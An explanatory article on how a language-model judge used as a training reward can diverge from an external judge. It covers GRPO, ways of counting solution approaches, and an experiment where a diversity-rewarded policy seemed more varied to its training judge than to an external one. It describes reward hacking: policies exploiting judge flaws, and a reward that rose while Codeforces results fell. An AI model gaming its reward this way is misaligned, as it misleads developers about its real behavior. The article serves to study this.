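# When a Training Judge Reports a Smaller Loss of Diversity than an External Judge

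## What is a training judge, and how does it differ from an external judge?

A training judge is a language model whose scores serve as the reward when developers train another language model by reinforcement learning. An external judge also scores the trained model's outputs, but developers never use its scores in the training. The two judges may give similar scores at the start of training and very different scores by the end.

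Reinforcement learning usually begins with a model, called the policy, that can already write passable answers. Developers give the policy prompts and score each complete answer it produces. An answer is called a rollout, and its score is called a reward. The developers then adjust the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Their intentions affect the weights only through the reward, so its source matters a great deal.

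### One step of GRPO

A common way to turn scores into changes of weights is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older method it replaced, proximal policy optimization, needs a second network of about the policy's own size to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO takes the average score of several rollouts to the same prompt as its estimate. One step goes like this:

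1. The policy produces a group of rollouts to one prompt. DeepSeekMath used 64 per question; many later projects use 8 or 16.
2. A scoring procedure gives each rollout a reward, rᵢ.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).
4. The weights shift so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A cap limits how much any one update can gain from changing a rollout's probability, and an optional penalty discourages drift away from a reference copy of the model.

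Suppose four rollouts score 7, 5, 5 and 3. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 1.41, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If the scorer gave every rollout two more points, the advantages would be the same, so uniform leniency cancels out. Scoring errors steer training when they favour one rollout over another for the same prompt. If all four rollouts score the same, the group contributes no reward signal.

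### Where the scores come from

Some tasks can be scored with an answer check, which tests the model's output against a known answer and doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model this way (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). A rule compared the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, and a compiler ran the model's programs against test cases. Researchers call training with such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

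A short story or a piece of advice has no correct answer to check it against. People could grade these, but hardly at the pace of training. R1-Zero's training run, for example, had 10,400 steps with 512 rollouts each, or more than five million rollouts. So developers use a language model to do the grading. It may be a general-purpose model with written instructions, or a model fine-tuned on graded examples to output only a number, which is usually called a reward model. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) call both "judges" in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*.

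The simplest form of score is a rating on a fixed scale. Liu and colleagues had their judges rate each answer from 0 to 9. They then averaged the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, instead of using the most likely score. This distinguishes rollouts more finely, which matters because GRPO uses only the differences between scores within a group.

A judge can also compare answers. In a pairwise preference, it picks the better of two. In a listwise ranking, as *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) defines it, the judge orders a whole set at once. Comparing every pair takes more compute in training, since a group of eight rollouts needs only eight ratings but contains 28 pairs. Liu and colleagues relied mainly on ratings for this reason. For R1's helpfulness reward, DeepSeek used comparisons to train a reward model that gives a single number.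 It collected 66,000 preference pairs, asking an earlier model to judge each pair four times with the answers in random order.

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual way of judging with a rubric, in which the judge decides separately whether an answer meets each of several written criteria, and a weighted combination of those decisions becomes the reward. The separate decisions show which criteria an answer failed, but the judge can still be biased. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that judges tend to prefer score options at particular positions in the rubric's list, and that reordering the criteria shifts the scores.

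All of these can grade answers one by one, but some qualities can only be judged across a set of answers. A policy that solves every problem by the same method may still write a flawless solution each time. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that scoring outputs individually will not detect the loss of variety, because the loss exists only in the set. A judge of diversity therefore has to look at many answers together. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave a judge all the correct rollouts to a problem and had it group them by solution method. A larger number of groups indicated a more diverse policy.

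### Two jobs for a judge

A training judge (or "in-loop judge") gives the scores used as reward when training a policy, while an external judge (or "held-out judge") is any judge whose scores are never used as reward for that policy. The same model can fill either role. An external judge need not be larger, more accurate or closer to human opinion than the training judge, although researchers try to pick one that is.

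An external judge may not be fully independent of training. Liu and colleagues used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as their reference. They fine-tuned smaller judges on its grades, trained policies on the smaller judges' scores, and then had gpt-oss-120b grade the policies on 1,000 test prompts. The large model counts as external because it gave the policies no reward. But its preferences still influenced the policies through the smaller judges, so its grades are less independent than those of a judge with no part in the process.

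The judge gap is the difference between two judges' scores for the same policy. Some gap is normal before training starts, since one judge may be stricter than the other. If the gap widens or changes direction during training while both judges keep the same weights and instructions, the cause must be either sampling noise or a change in what the policy writes.

### How a sound instrument becomes unsound

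Developers normally test a judge by running it on a fixed collection of outputs and comparing its verdicts with those of people or a stronger model. The resulting accuracy is an average over outputs like those in the collection.

A judge might overrate answers containing a certain reassuring phrase, which an untrained policy writes once in a hundred rollouts. A test on 500 outputs would contain about five such cases, so the judge would pass easily, and it would be nearly accurate for that policy. If it then becomes the training judge, rollouts with the phrase tend to score above others in their group, and each update makes the phrase a little more common. After enough steps, the phrase may appear in most rollouts and the score may mainly reflect the judge's error, even though the judge has not changed and would get the same result on the original test.

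Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) also note a more general problem in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*. As a policy trains, it moves steadily further from the text on which developers fitted the reward model, so the reward model has to extrapolate. GRPO's drift penalty is supposed to limit this, but developers often set it low or leave it out. Its weight was 0.04 in DeepSeekMath and 0.001 for R1-Zero, and Liu and colleagues used none because they saw no benefit from it. DeepSeekMath also tried to address the problem by repeatedly retraining the reward model on the policy's latest outputs.

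If this account is right, a judge's accuracy on fixed outputs should be a poor guide to how well it holds up in training, and recent experiments support this. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned judges that reason before scoring and judges that score directly. The two kinds performed fairly similarly on a fixed test, but training against them produced very different policies. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) trained the same starting policy against two judges. The policy learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one.

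This is called reward hacking, which means earning reward through flaws in how it is computed instead of by doing the intended task. It can happen without any intent by the policy, as long as the reward has a flaw and the training algorithm reinforces whatever scores well. DeepSeek documented a clear example while training on its helpfulness reward model. The reward kept rising while the policy's results on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, and it used no learned reward models for reasoning tasks.

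The Codeforces result was informative because it did not come from the reward model. An external judge can also provide evidence independent of the reward model when answers can't be checked directly, but a gap between its results and the training judge's does not by itself prove reward hacking.

### Why diversity is worth measuring

Variety in a model's answers is most directly useful in repeated sampling, where the model gets several attempts at a problem. If sixteen attempts all use the same bad idea, they are worth little more than one. Lee and colleagues tested this on the small model Llama-3.2-3B, always with sixteen attempts per problem. The majority vote was correct on 45.0% of problems when all the attempts followed one approach, and on 57.4% when they were spread over four. The share of problems with at least one correct attempt, known as pass@16, rose from 69.3% to 77.0%.

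Training also needs variety, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce strategies that the policy samples. In creative writing, variety is part of what readers want.

Reinforcement learning often reduces the diversity of a model's answers. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss without a judge, using tasks where a program can identify which of several valid solutions a model has given. Correct answers from Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, became less varied in 14 of 15 comparisons. The model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 afterwards.

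This seems odd at first, because an answer check gives every correct answer the same reward. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) shows that when training maximises reward minus a drift penalty, the ideal policy multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. Two correct answers that began at odds of three to one should therefore stay at three to one. d'Aliberti and colleagues attribute the problem to sampling. The more common answer appears in more rollouts, so it gets more reinforcement and becomes even more common. The rarer one eventually stops appearing, and then nothing in the training brings it back.

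The narrowing can spread to problems the policy has never solved. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) compared policies during training with the original models before training, given the same number of samples. The policies in training solved questions faster at first but solved fewer in total, and they produced fewer distinct answers even on questions they had not yet solved.

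Reinforcement learning does not always cause most of the loss, however. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much outputs differed in meaning as the Olmo 3 family of models went through successive stages of training. In one line of models, supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates example answers, removed 62% of the original diversity on average. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the untuned model removed only 7%. Losses on individual tasks can be much larger than the average. In another line, the reinforcement learning stage alone removed 37% of the original diversity on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On creative writing, both fully trained lines beat the original model in more than 97% of comparisons, but the effective number of different stories in sixteen attempts fell from 6.9 to about 2.6.

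Lee and colleagues trained a policy on mathematics problems and rewarded it directly for diversity, as measured by a judge. Over one training run, the diversity score from this training judge fell by 18%, while the score from an external judge fell by 38% for the same policy.

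## How can a judge count the different ways a model solves a problem?

To count approaches, a judge needs a rule for when two correct solutions count as the same approach. *Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0. Two rollouts apply the quadratic formula, but one writes out every step of the arithmetic and the other simplifies at once. A third factors the left side into (x − 2)(x − 3). All three texts look different, but the first two use the same method.

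Lee and colleagues separate these two kinds of variety. Surface diversity is variation in wording, notation or layout, like the difference between the first two rollouts. Approach diversity is variation in the strategy used to reach a correct answer. By their definition, two correct solutions follow different approaches if they differ meaningfully in at least one of three respects:

- **Mathematical tools:** the techniques the solution uses, such as algebra or geometry.
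- **Structural definitions:** how the solution sets up the problem, for instance by defining an auxiliary function instead of substituting directly.
- **Representational viewpoint:** how the solution pictures the problem, for instance by placing a figure on coordinate axes or by reasoning from its geometric properties alone.

Mathematics teachers have used similar distinctions for some time. *The state of South African mathematics education* quotes the education researcher Roza Leikin, who distinguishes solutions by their representations, by the definitions or theorems they rely on, and by the branch of mathematics their tools come from. The difficulty with Lee and colleagues' definition is the word "meaningfully", which leaves much to the judgment of whoever applies it.

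### Why word overlap and embeddings fall short

Before researchers used judges, they measured diversity in ways that took less compute and didn't require defining what counts as an approach. Bigram distance is one minus the fraction of two-word sequences found in either solution that appear in both. Cosine distance uses an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and then measures the angle between the two lists.

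Lee and colleagues compared both measures with human judgments of pairs of solutions and found errors in both directions. In one case, solutions A and B both used the discriminant of a quadratic but with different algebra, while B and C used different methods in similar notation. Both measures rated A and B as the more diverse pair.

One cause is text that nearly every correct solution contains, such as the restated conditions, the usual first steps and the formatting of the answer. The part that reveals the approach can be small, and the rest of the text dilutes it. To measure this overlap, the researchers took each word in a solution, found the fraction of correct solutions to the same problem that contained it, and averaged the results. The median across problems was 61.2%. On problems above the median, both measures were much worse at telling whether two solutions used the same approach.

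Rewording is the other cause. The researchers had solutions rewritten without changing the approach, at first with only local edits, such as changing y = mx + b to mx − y + b = 0. After these edits alone, pairs of solutions that shared an approach were further apart than original pairs that used different approaches. Also changing the whole presentation, such as from wordy to compact, added little distance. A policy rewarded for bigram or cosine distance could therefore earn its reward by rephrasing.

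Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025) had already tried to get around this problem in *Reasoning Path Divergence*. Their metric uses a language model to summarise each solution as a short list of steps. It then matches each step in the shorter list to the closest step in the longer one and averages the distances. For each of 100 problems, they used the metric to pick the two most different solutions, then asked a separate judge whether the strategies differed. They did in 53% of cases, compared with 40% when the pairs were picked by comparing embeddings of the full texts and 27% when they were picked at random. The summaries clearly help, though nearly half the pairs chosen with them still shared a strategy.

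Lee and colleagues then gave five measures a harder test, including this one, another measure of word overlap and a count of distinct equations. Each measure had to rank two sets of four solutions to the same problem, where one set contained one more approach than the other. Guessing would be right half the time. The test had three tiers:

- **Tier 1:** one approach against two.
- **Tier 2:** two approaches against three.
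- **Tier 3:** three approaches against four.

All five measures did well in the first tier and much worse in the other two. When every solution in a set follows the same approach, the texts tend to be so alike that almost any measure can detect it. Once a set contains two approaches, its texts already vary a lot, so a third adds little that these measures can detect. The pattern held for solutions from three base models, with other embedding models, and on the harder olympiad problems of OlympiadBench. In a separate test on single pairs, the step-matching metric did no better than bigram distance.

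The tiers depend on a judge's count of the approaches in each set, so the test shows only that the five measures disagree with the judge. The comparison with people's verdicts is more direct evidence, but it covers only bigram and cosine distance, on 20 problems.

### Choosing problems that have several approaches

A low count is weak evidence that a model lacks diversity if the problem has only one sensible solution. Ju and colleagues looked at 1,600 problems with at least ten solutions each. For 58% of the problems, their judge found that all the solutions followed essentially one strategy. Lee and colleagues therefore filtered their problems first, starting from the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics.

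They first dropped problems that the small model Qwen3-4B solved in fewer than a fifth of its attempts, and problems with very short solutions. For each remaining problem, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 proposed four approaches. Qwen3-4B then tried each approach eight times, and the researchers kept an approach only if at least one attempt reached the correct answer. This removed approaches that were valid but too hard for a model of that size. Finally, GPT-5.2 judged whether the remaining approaches were really distinct, and the researchers kept a problem if it had at least three distinct approaches.

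About a third of the MATH problems passed (2,469), and the researchers set aside 469 of them for evaluation. In OlympiadBench, 48.6% of problems passed, but in GSM8K only nine of 1,319 school problems did (0.7%). A coverage score from this method therefore describes a policy's behavior only on problems where it has a choice of approaches, which excludes many easy problems.

### From rollouts to groups

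The judge that sorts rollouts is also GPT-5.2. Lee and colleagues gave it only correct solutions and worked in stages:

1. They split the solutions to one problem into chunks of at most eight.
2. The judge sorted each chunk into groups by approach, giving each group a short name and a sentence or two on its core idea.
3. They took one representative from each group, and the judge sorted all the representatives together, using the same prompt.
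4. Each solution then joined the final group of its representative.

With 64 correct rollouts, the judge does eight small sorting tasks and one final one. A single large task would be harder because the judge would have to consider dozens of long solutions at once. *Poly-EPO* (2026), which also uses a judge to group solutions, lists this as a limitation of sorting everything in one call. If the judge wrongly separates two solutions within a chunk, it can still reunite them in the final task through their representatives, but no later step separates solutions that it wrongly grouped together.

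The prompt also encourages the judge to merge groups. In early trials with a simple prompt, the judge separated solutions that used the same idea because they differed in notation, formatting or a final verification step. The researchers therefore listed differences that should never create a new group, including variable names, the order of steps, the level of detail and equivalent reformulations of the same idea. Two solutions should usually go together if one sentence could explain why both work, and they should also go together if the judge is in doubt. Before answering, the judge had to check every pair of groups and merge any that differed only in execution.

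These instructions still leave room for judgement. The prompt's example of two different viewpoints is slope as a ratio and slope as a trigonometric angle, but a judge could just as well call one an equivalent reformulation of the other.

Counting approaches can be hard, as in a problem from the study where the model had to find the length of an angle bisector in a triangle with sides 9, 12 and 15. Six rollouts got the right answer, and all six began by using the angle bisector theorem to divide the opposite side into lengths of 5 and 4. Four then used the standard formula for the length of a bisector, one used Stewart's theorem and one used the law of cosines. A judge could count these as three approaches, or as two because the bisector formula follows from Stewart's theorem. A strict judge might count a single approach with three ways of finishing the calculation.

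### How closely the judge matches people

Lee and colleagues compared the judge's labels with human labels on 80 pairs of correct solutions, four pairs for each of 20 problems. They chose the pairs so that, by their own reading, half shared an approach and half did not. Seventeen annotators, all with at least a bachelor's degree in an engineering-related field, gave each pair two independent labels, and the researchers resolved disagreements themselves. They had developed the judge's prompt on separate examples, so it was not tuned to these 80 pairs.

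The two annotators agreed on 64 of the 80 pairs (80%). The judge matched the final labels on 85%. It differed from the annotators on only two of the 64 pairs where they agreed.

The judge did well on the clear pairs but not on the disputed ones. Its 85% match amounts to 68 pairs, of which 62 were clear, so it agreed with the researchers' ruling on only six of the 16 pairs that had divided the annotators. Tossing a coin would match about eight. Sixteen pairs are too few to show that the judge is worse than chance on hard cases, but there is no evidence here that it is better. A second judge, built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, also matched 85% of the labels but missed seven of the clear pairs, so two judges with the same overall accuracy can still classify pairs differently.

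Annotators also found some subjects harder than others, agreeing on 91% of pairs in intermediate algebra but on only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability. With half the pairs in each category, random answers would agree about 50% of the time, so 67% is weak agreement. There may often be no settled human answer for a judge to match outside algebra.

All 80 pairs came from base models, which had not gone through reinforcement learning of this kind. So the check supports using the judge on ordinary solutions, but it can't show how the judge would handle text from a policy that had learned to get high scores from a judge.

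### Where other researchers draw the line

Other groups have written quite different rules into their prompts. Hu and colleagues tell their judge to separate solutions only when the overall strategies are "completely distinct", and to ignore differences in individual steps. *Poly-EPO* instead tells its judge to group two solutions together only if they have the same overall strategy and use the same method at every key step. In its example of an equation with absolute values, solutions that consider the positive and negative cases go in one group, and a solution that squares both sides goes in another. A judge following Hu and colleagues' prompt could easily put all of these solutions in one group.

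*FlowBalance* (2026) uses two prompts. The first has a model summarise the strategy of each solution, and the second has a model sort the anonymous summaries. Sorting summaries instead of full solutions should reduce the influence of wording and layout, but the second prompt still needs a rule for when two strategies are different. Under its instructions, generating functions, which store the answers to a counting problem as the coefficients of a polynomial, are a different strategy from direct counting.

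*Beyond Accuracy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the other choice, which is also reasonable, for at least one problem. The problem asks how many towers of eight cubes a child can build from two red, three blue and four green ones. The paper lists two strategies, which are to arrange all nine cubes and remove the last, or to count separately according to which colour is left over. It files generating functions under the second, as an algebraic way of writing the same cases.

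That study also used a different method, because people set the boundaries between strategies before any model sorted solutions. The researchers collected human solutions to 80 competition problems and grouped them into 217 strategies. Two AI coders then matched each new solution to a strategy on the list for its problem or marked it as new. While drawing up the lists, human coders agreed on 93.3% of decisions about whether a candidate strategy was present. The two AI coders gave the same strategy label to 85.4% of 924 solutions. When people checked a sample of solutions on which the AI coders had agreed, they chose the same label as the AI coders 84.7% of the time. Even with a fixed list, agreement between two models did not guarantee agreement with people. Preparing the lists also took so much expert work that the study covered only 80 problems.

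Judges group responses more accurately when the categories are clearer. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), which groups short factual answers by meaning, cites audits that found such grouping about 94% accurate. It also distinguishes two possible errors: splitting one answer into two groups, which makes the responses look more varied than they are, and merging two different answers, which makes them look less varied. These errors have the same effects when a judge groups approaches to a problem, and they can change the score substantially.

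### Turning groups into a score

Lee and colleagues use coverage, the expected number of distinct approaches in a random sample of N correct rollouts. They set N to 16 and call the result Cov@16. The number of groups alone would be a poor score, because a policy with more correct rollouts has more chances to produce a rare approach, and an approach that appears once would count as much as one that appears sixty times.

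Suppose a problem has M correct rollouts, and the judge sorts them into groups of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on. A sample of N misses group i only if all N rollouts come from the other M − nᵢ. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, the chance of missing the group is C(M − nᵢ, N) / C(M, N). Coverage adds up the chances of including each group:

Cov@N = Σᵢ [1 − C(M − nᵢ, N) / C(M, N)]

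If 64 correct rollouts fall into groups of 60 and 4, a sample of 16 must include the large group, since only four rollouts lie outside it. That group adds 1 to Cov@16. A sample misses the small group with probability C(60, 16) / C(64, 16), or about 0.31, so the small group adds about 0.69 and Cov@16 is about 1.69.

Now suppose another judge reads the same 64 rollouts and divides the group of 60 into two groups of 30. A sample of 16 will almost certainly include both, so the score rises to about 2.69. Not a word of the solutions has changed. A few other ways of sorting the same rollouts give these scores:

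| Group sizes | Cov@16 |
|---|---|
| 64 | 1.00 |
| 60, 4 | 1.69 |
| 30, 30, 4 | 2.69 |
| 56, 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.69 |

The last row shows that a judge can also raise the score without dividing a large group. A rollout in a group of its own has a 16 in 64 chance of appearing in the sample, so it adds 0.25 to the score. Four such rollouts add as much as splitting the main group in half. A judge that puts slightly too many odd-looking solutions in groups of their own can therefore raise the score considerably.

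A policy's overall score is an average over many problems, 150 in the study's training experiments, so a disagreement between judges on one problem hardly matters, but a consistent difference in how they count does. If one judge counted one more approach than the other on half the problems, their averages would differ by 0.5, about as much as ordinary GRPO training lowered coverage in the study's main comparison.

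Using the same judge before and after training removes some of this problem, but percentage changes still depend on how finely the judge divides approaches. Suppose training eliminates the group of 4 in the example, leaving only the approach that accounted for 60 rollouts. The judge that counts this as one approach reports a fall from 1.69 to 1.00, or 41%. The judge that divides it into two equal groups reports a fall from 2.69 to 2.00, or 26%, even though both scores fall by 0.69. This arithmetic alone can't explain the falls of 18% and 38% in Lee and colleagues' experiment, because there the judge with the higher starting score also reported the larger percentage fall.

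## What happened when a model was rewarded for the diversity its judge saw?

The falls of 18% and 38% come from a training run in which Lee and colleagues gave a policy a bonus for each correct solution that a judge found unusual. They had already trained policies with rewards for varied wording and varied equations, but those policies still used fewer approaches than the base model. An obvious next step was to have a judge sort the solutions by approach and base the reward on that sorting.

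### How they set up the training

The policy was the base model Qwen2.5-3B, trained for 100 steps on problems from MATH. At each step it wrote eight rollouts for each of 128 problems, so a judge had up to 12,800 sets of rollouts to sort in a single run. GPT-5.2 would have been expensive for that. Lee and colleagues instead used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, as the training judge and GPT-5.2 as the external judge. The Qwen judge used the same prompt and could spend up to 2,048 tokens on reasoning before it answered. The researchers had checked GPT-5.2's groupings against people's, but they report no such check for the Qwen judge.

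Lee and colleagues added the bonus through DIVER, a framework that Hu, Zhang and colleagues built on GRPO (*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, 2025). A wrong rollout earns 0, and a correct one earns 1 plus a weighted diversity bonus. The weight is 0.1 in the DIVER paper. Lee and colleagues presumably used the same weight, since they took the settings they do not list from the official code.

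The bonus goes only to correct rollouts for a practical reason. When Hu, Zhang and colleagues let wrong rollouts earn it too, test accuracy dropped badly and the rollouts became extremely long, because long text scored as more diverse. The restriction removes that incentive, but a rollout counts as correct whenever its final answer matches the known one, even if its reasoning is muddled.

### Three formulas for the bonus

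The judge sorts the correct rollouts to a problem by approach. Each resulting set is a cluster, a word that keeps it apart from the GRPO group of eight rollouts. If a rollout's cluster has n members, counting itself, its bonus is one of these:

- **Sqrt:** 1/√n
- **Sqrt+prior:** √((1 + α)/(n + α)), with α = 2
- **Linear:** 1/n

All three give a rollout in a cluster of its own the full bonus of 1, and they differ in how fast the bonus shrinks as the cluster grows:

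| Cluster size | Sqrt | Sqrt+prior | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.14 |

Lee and colleagues chose Sqrt because, for a given number of approaches, the total bonus is largest when the rollouts are spread evenly across them. With eight rollouts and two approaches, the total is 3.65 for a seven-to-one split and 4.00 for an even split. Coverage also rises when a policy uses its approaches more evenly. Under Linear, the bonuses in each cluster always add up to 1, so the total depends only on the number of clusters and is 2 for both splits.

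Sqrt+prior is a softer version of Sqrt, meant to allow for the small number of rollouts. With only eight rollouts, an approach that appears once may be rare or may have appeared only once by chance, so Sqrt+prior gives less weight to differences in how often approaches appear.

DIVER also caps the bonus at 0.65, and Lee and colleagues do not say whether they kept the cap for these rewards. If they did, every cluster of one to five rollouts would earn exactly 0.65 under Sqrt+prior, and the reward would only distinguish clusters of six or more from the rest.

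### What the bonus does inside one group

Neither paper works through an example of these bonuses inside GRPO, but the formulas are simple enough to do it by hand. Suppose all eight rollouts to a problem are correct, and the judge puts seven in one cluster and sets one apart. With the Sqrt bonus and a weight of 0.1:

1. The lone rollout earns 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.100, and each of the others earns 1 + 0.1 × 0.378 = 1.038.
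2. The mean is 1.046, so the lone rollout is 0.054 above it and the others are 0.008 below it.
3. The standard deviation is 0.022.
4. Dividing by it gives the lone rollout an advantage of about +2.47 and each of the others about −0.35.

The standard deviation follows the code of verl, the open-source training framework that both research teams used. By default, verl divides by the standard deviation, which it computes with a divisor of seven for eight rollouts. The formula in the DIVER paper uses a divisor of eight, which would make the advantage +2.65.

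The other two formulas give the same result. Under Sqrt+prior the two rewards are 0.042 apart, and under Linear they are 0.086 apart, but the standard deviation shrinks or grows in proportion and the advantage is +2.47 every time. With eight correct rollouts in two clusters of different sizes, only the sizes matter:

| Split of eight correct rollouts | Advantage in smaller cluster | Advantage in larger cluster |
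|---|---|---|
| 7 and 1 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| 6 and 2 | +1.62 | −0.54 |
| 5 and 3 | +1.21 | −0.72 |
| 4 and 4 | 0 | 0 |

(A cap of 0.65 would change this only where it made the two bonuses equal.) With three clusters, the choice of formula makes only a small difference. If the judge finds clusters of five, two and one, the lone rollout gets between +1.8 and +2.2, depending on the formula. So it is not very surprising that the three variants ended up with similar diversity, or that other values of α made no difference.

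An advantage of +2.47 is the largest GRPO can give in a group of eight. A rollout gets the same advantage when it is the only correct one, for instance when the policy solves a hard problem for the first time. Before division by the standard deviation, that rollout would be 0.96 above its group's mean, and the unusual one only 0.054 above. The division gives both the same advantage, so neither the small weight of 0.1 nor DIVER's practice of lowering it during training limits the bonus in an all-correct group.

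In groups with some wrong answers, however, correctness determines nearly all of the reward signal. If four rollouts are wrong and the judge puts three of the four correct ones together and leaves the fourth alone, the lone rollout gets about +0.99 and the other correct ones +0.92. The judge therefore has the most influence on problems the policy already solves every time, where plain GRPO would give no reward signal. Hu, Zhang and colleagues found that the share of such problems grew during their own training runs.

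Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, also trained with a bonus for unusual responses. They dropped the division by the standard deviation because it "amplifies the noise in dense rewards". Lee and colleagues cite that work as a precedent for the Linear formula but do not say that they dropped the division too.

If the judge's clusters were always right, rare approaches would gain and common ones would lose a little until the approaches were balanced. But a rollout alone in its cluster gets +2.47 even when the judge has put it there by mistake. If it uses the same method as the others but adds a final check that the judge mistakes for a new approach, the policy becomes more likely to add such checks. Conversely, a solution that does use a different approach gets −0.35 if the judge leaves it in the large cluster.

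### Two judges, two results

After training, both judges sorted the policies' correct solutions to the same 150 problems. The table gives the coverage scores (Cov@16) that Lee and colleagues published, with percentage changes calculated from them:

| Policy | GPT-5.2 (external) | From base | From GRPO | Qwen (training) | From base | From GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.302 | | | 2.031 | | |
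| Plain GRPO | 1.786 | −22% | | 1.702 | −16% | |
| Sqrt | 1.426 | −38% | −20% | 1.657 | −18% | −3% |
| Sqrt+prior | 1.499 | −35% | −16% | 1.786 | −12% | +5% |
| Linear | 1.492 | −35% | −16% | 1.708 | −16% | 0% |

The model trained with the bonus was less diverse than the base model by both judges' counts. Comparing it with plain GRPO is more useful, because a developer who wants an accurate policy will train the model either way and has to decide whether to add the bonus.

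Whether the bonus in Sqrt+prior helped depends on the judge. Sqrt+prior scores 5% higher than plain GRPO with the Qwen judge used in training, so a developer who looked only at that score would think the bonus had worked at least modestly and keep the method. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, it scores 16% lower than plain GRPO, which would suggest that the bonus did harm and should have been left out.

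The disagreement is less stark for the other two. Under Linear, the Qwen judge's diversity score was practically the same as under plain GRPO. Under Sqrt, the run behind the 18% and 38%, even the training judge's score was slightly worse than under plain GRPO. A developer watching that run would have had some reason to think the bonus wasn't helping, but would not have known how much diversity the policy had lost by the other judge's count.

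Both judges also rank the three bonuses in the same order, with Sqrt+prior highest, then Linear, then Sqrt. Going by GPT-5.2's scores, someone relying on the training judge would have picked the best of the three formulas but been misled about whether to use any of them.

The percentages somewhat understate the losses, because any set of solutions contains at least one approach and coverage therefore can't fall below 1. In the Sqrt run, GPT-5.2's count of approaches beyond the first fell by about two thirds (from 1.302 to 0.426), and the Qwen judge's count fell by a little over a third (from 1.031 to 0.657).

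Some of these differences could be luck, since two training runs with the same settings and different random seeds won't give the same policy. When the researchers repeated plain GRPO with three seeds, GPT-5.2's coverage score averaged 1.707, with a standard deviation of 0.091. The plain GRPO run in the table scored 1.786, so it was more diverse than average. The policies trained on the judge's bonus score 12% to 16% below the three-seed average, compared with 16% to 20% below the run in the table. The smaller gap is still between 2.3 and 3.1 standard deviations. The evidence for the 5% improvement by the Qwen judge's count is weaker. That improvement is a difference of only 0.084, and the Qwen judge didn't score any repeated runs. If its scores vary about as much as GPT-5.2's, an improvement of that size could easily be chance.

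### Accuracy gave no warning

Developers would usually also check accuracy on separate problems, and by that measure all three runs went well. Lee and colleagues gave each policy 32 attempts at every problem in OlympiadBench. On average, 15.2% of the base model's attempts were correct, compared with 27.8% after plain GRPO and between 29.4% and 29.7% with the judge's bonus, depending on the formula. Three seeds of plain GRPO averaged 28.4%, so the bonus may have helped accuracy slightly and didn't hurt it.

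Pass@32, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, showed no sign that a policy had lost a third or more of its coverage, though one might expect it to reveal a loss of variety. It was 60.3% for the base model, 64.4% after plain GRPO, and 65.0%, 64.3% and 66.2% with Sqrt, Sqrt+prior and Linear, respectively.

Training can raise pass@32 while reducing variety because it also changes how often a single attempt is correct. A policy whose typical attempt is nearly twice as likely to succeed will solve more problems in 32 tries even if its attempts have become more alike. Plain GRPO shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. These results are consistent with the finding that spreading sixteen attempts over more approaches solves more problems, because in that experiment the researchers chose the sets of attempts so that a single attempt was equally likely to be correct in each.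 The two measurements also used different problems, with coverage measured on MATH and accuracy on the harder OlympiadBench.

DIVER's rule of rewarding only correct solutions probably accounts for some of the accuracy, because it keeps the policy from trading right answers for variety. Neither the rule nor the answer check shows whether the variety is real.

### When the judges changed places

Before training, GPT-5.2 counted an average of 0.27 more approaches than the Qwen judge. After plain GRPO it still counted more, but only by 0.08, so the gap can narrow without any judge in the reward. After training with the judge's bonus, the Qwen judge counted more in all three cases, by 0.22 to 0.29.

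Lee and colleagues tracked both scores through the Sqrt run by having the two judges sort solutions from checkpoints, copies of the policy saved during training. Both scores fell, but GPT-5.2's fell much faster, and the two scores crossed "within the first few steps" of the 100. At 128 problems per step, the policy had probably practised on well under a tenth of the run's problems by then. A developer who compared the judges only at the end would have found the reversal long after it happened.

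The researchers think the reversal happened because the policy learned "judge-specific preferences", writing solutions that only the training judge counted as different while its real range of strategies shrank. They conclude that simply adding a language model judge to the reward cannot preserve approach diversity, and they leave open how to build a diversity reward that stays reliable once a policy trains on it.

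The scores fit that reading, but the evidence is indirect because the paper includes no examples of solutions that the Qwen judge separated and GPT-5.2 grouped together. Lee and colleagues note that they tested the judge's bonus on only one size of policy, and that larger models may behave differently.

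## Did training against the judge cause the gap?

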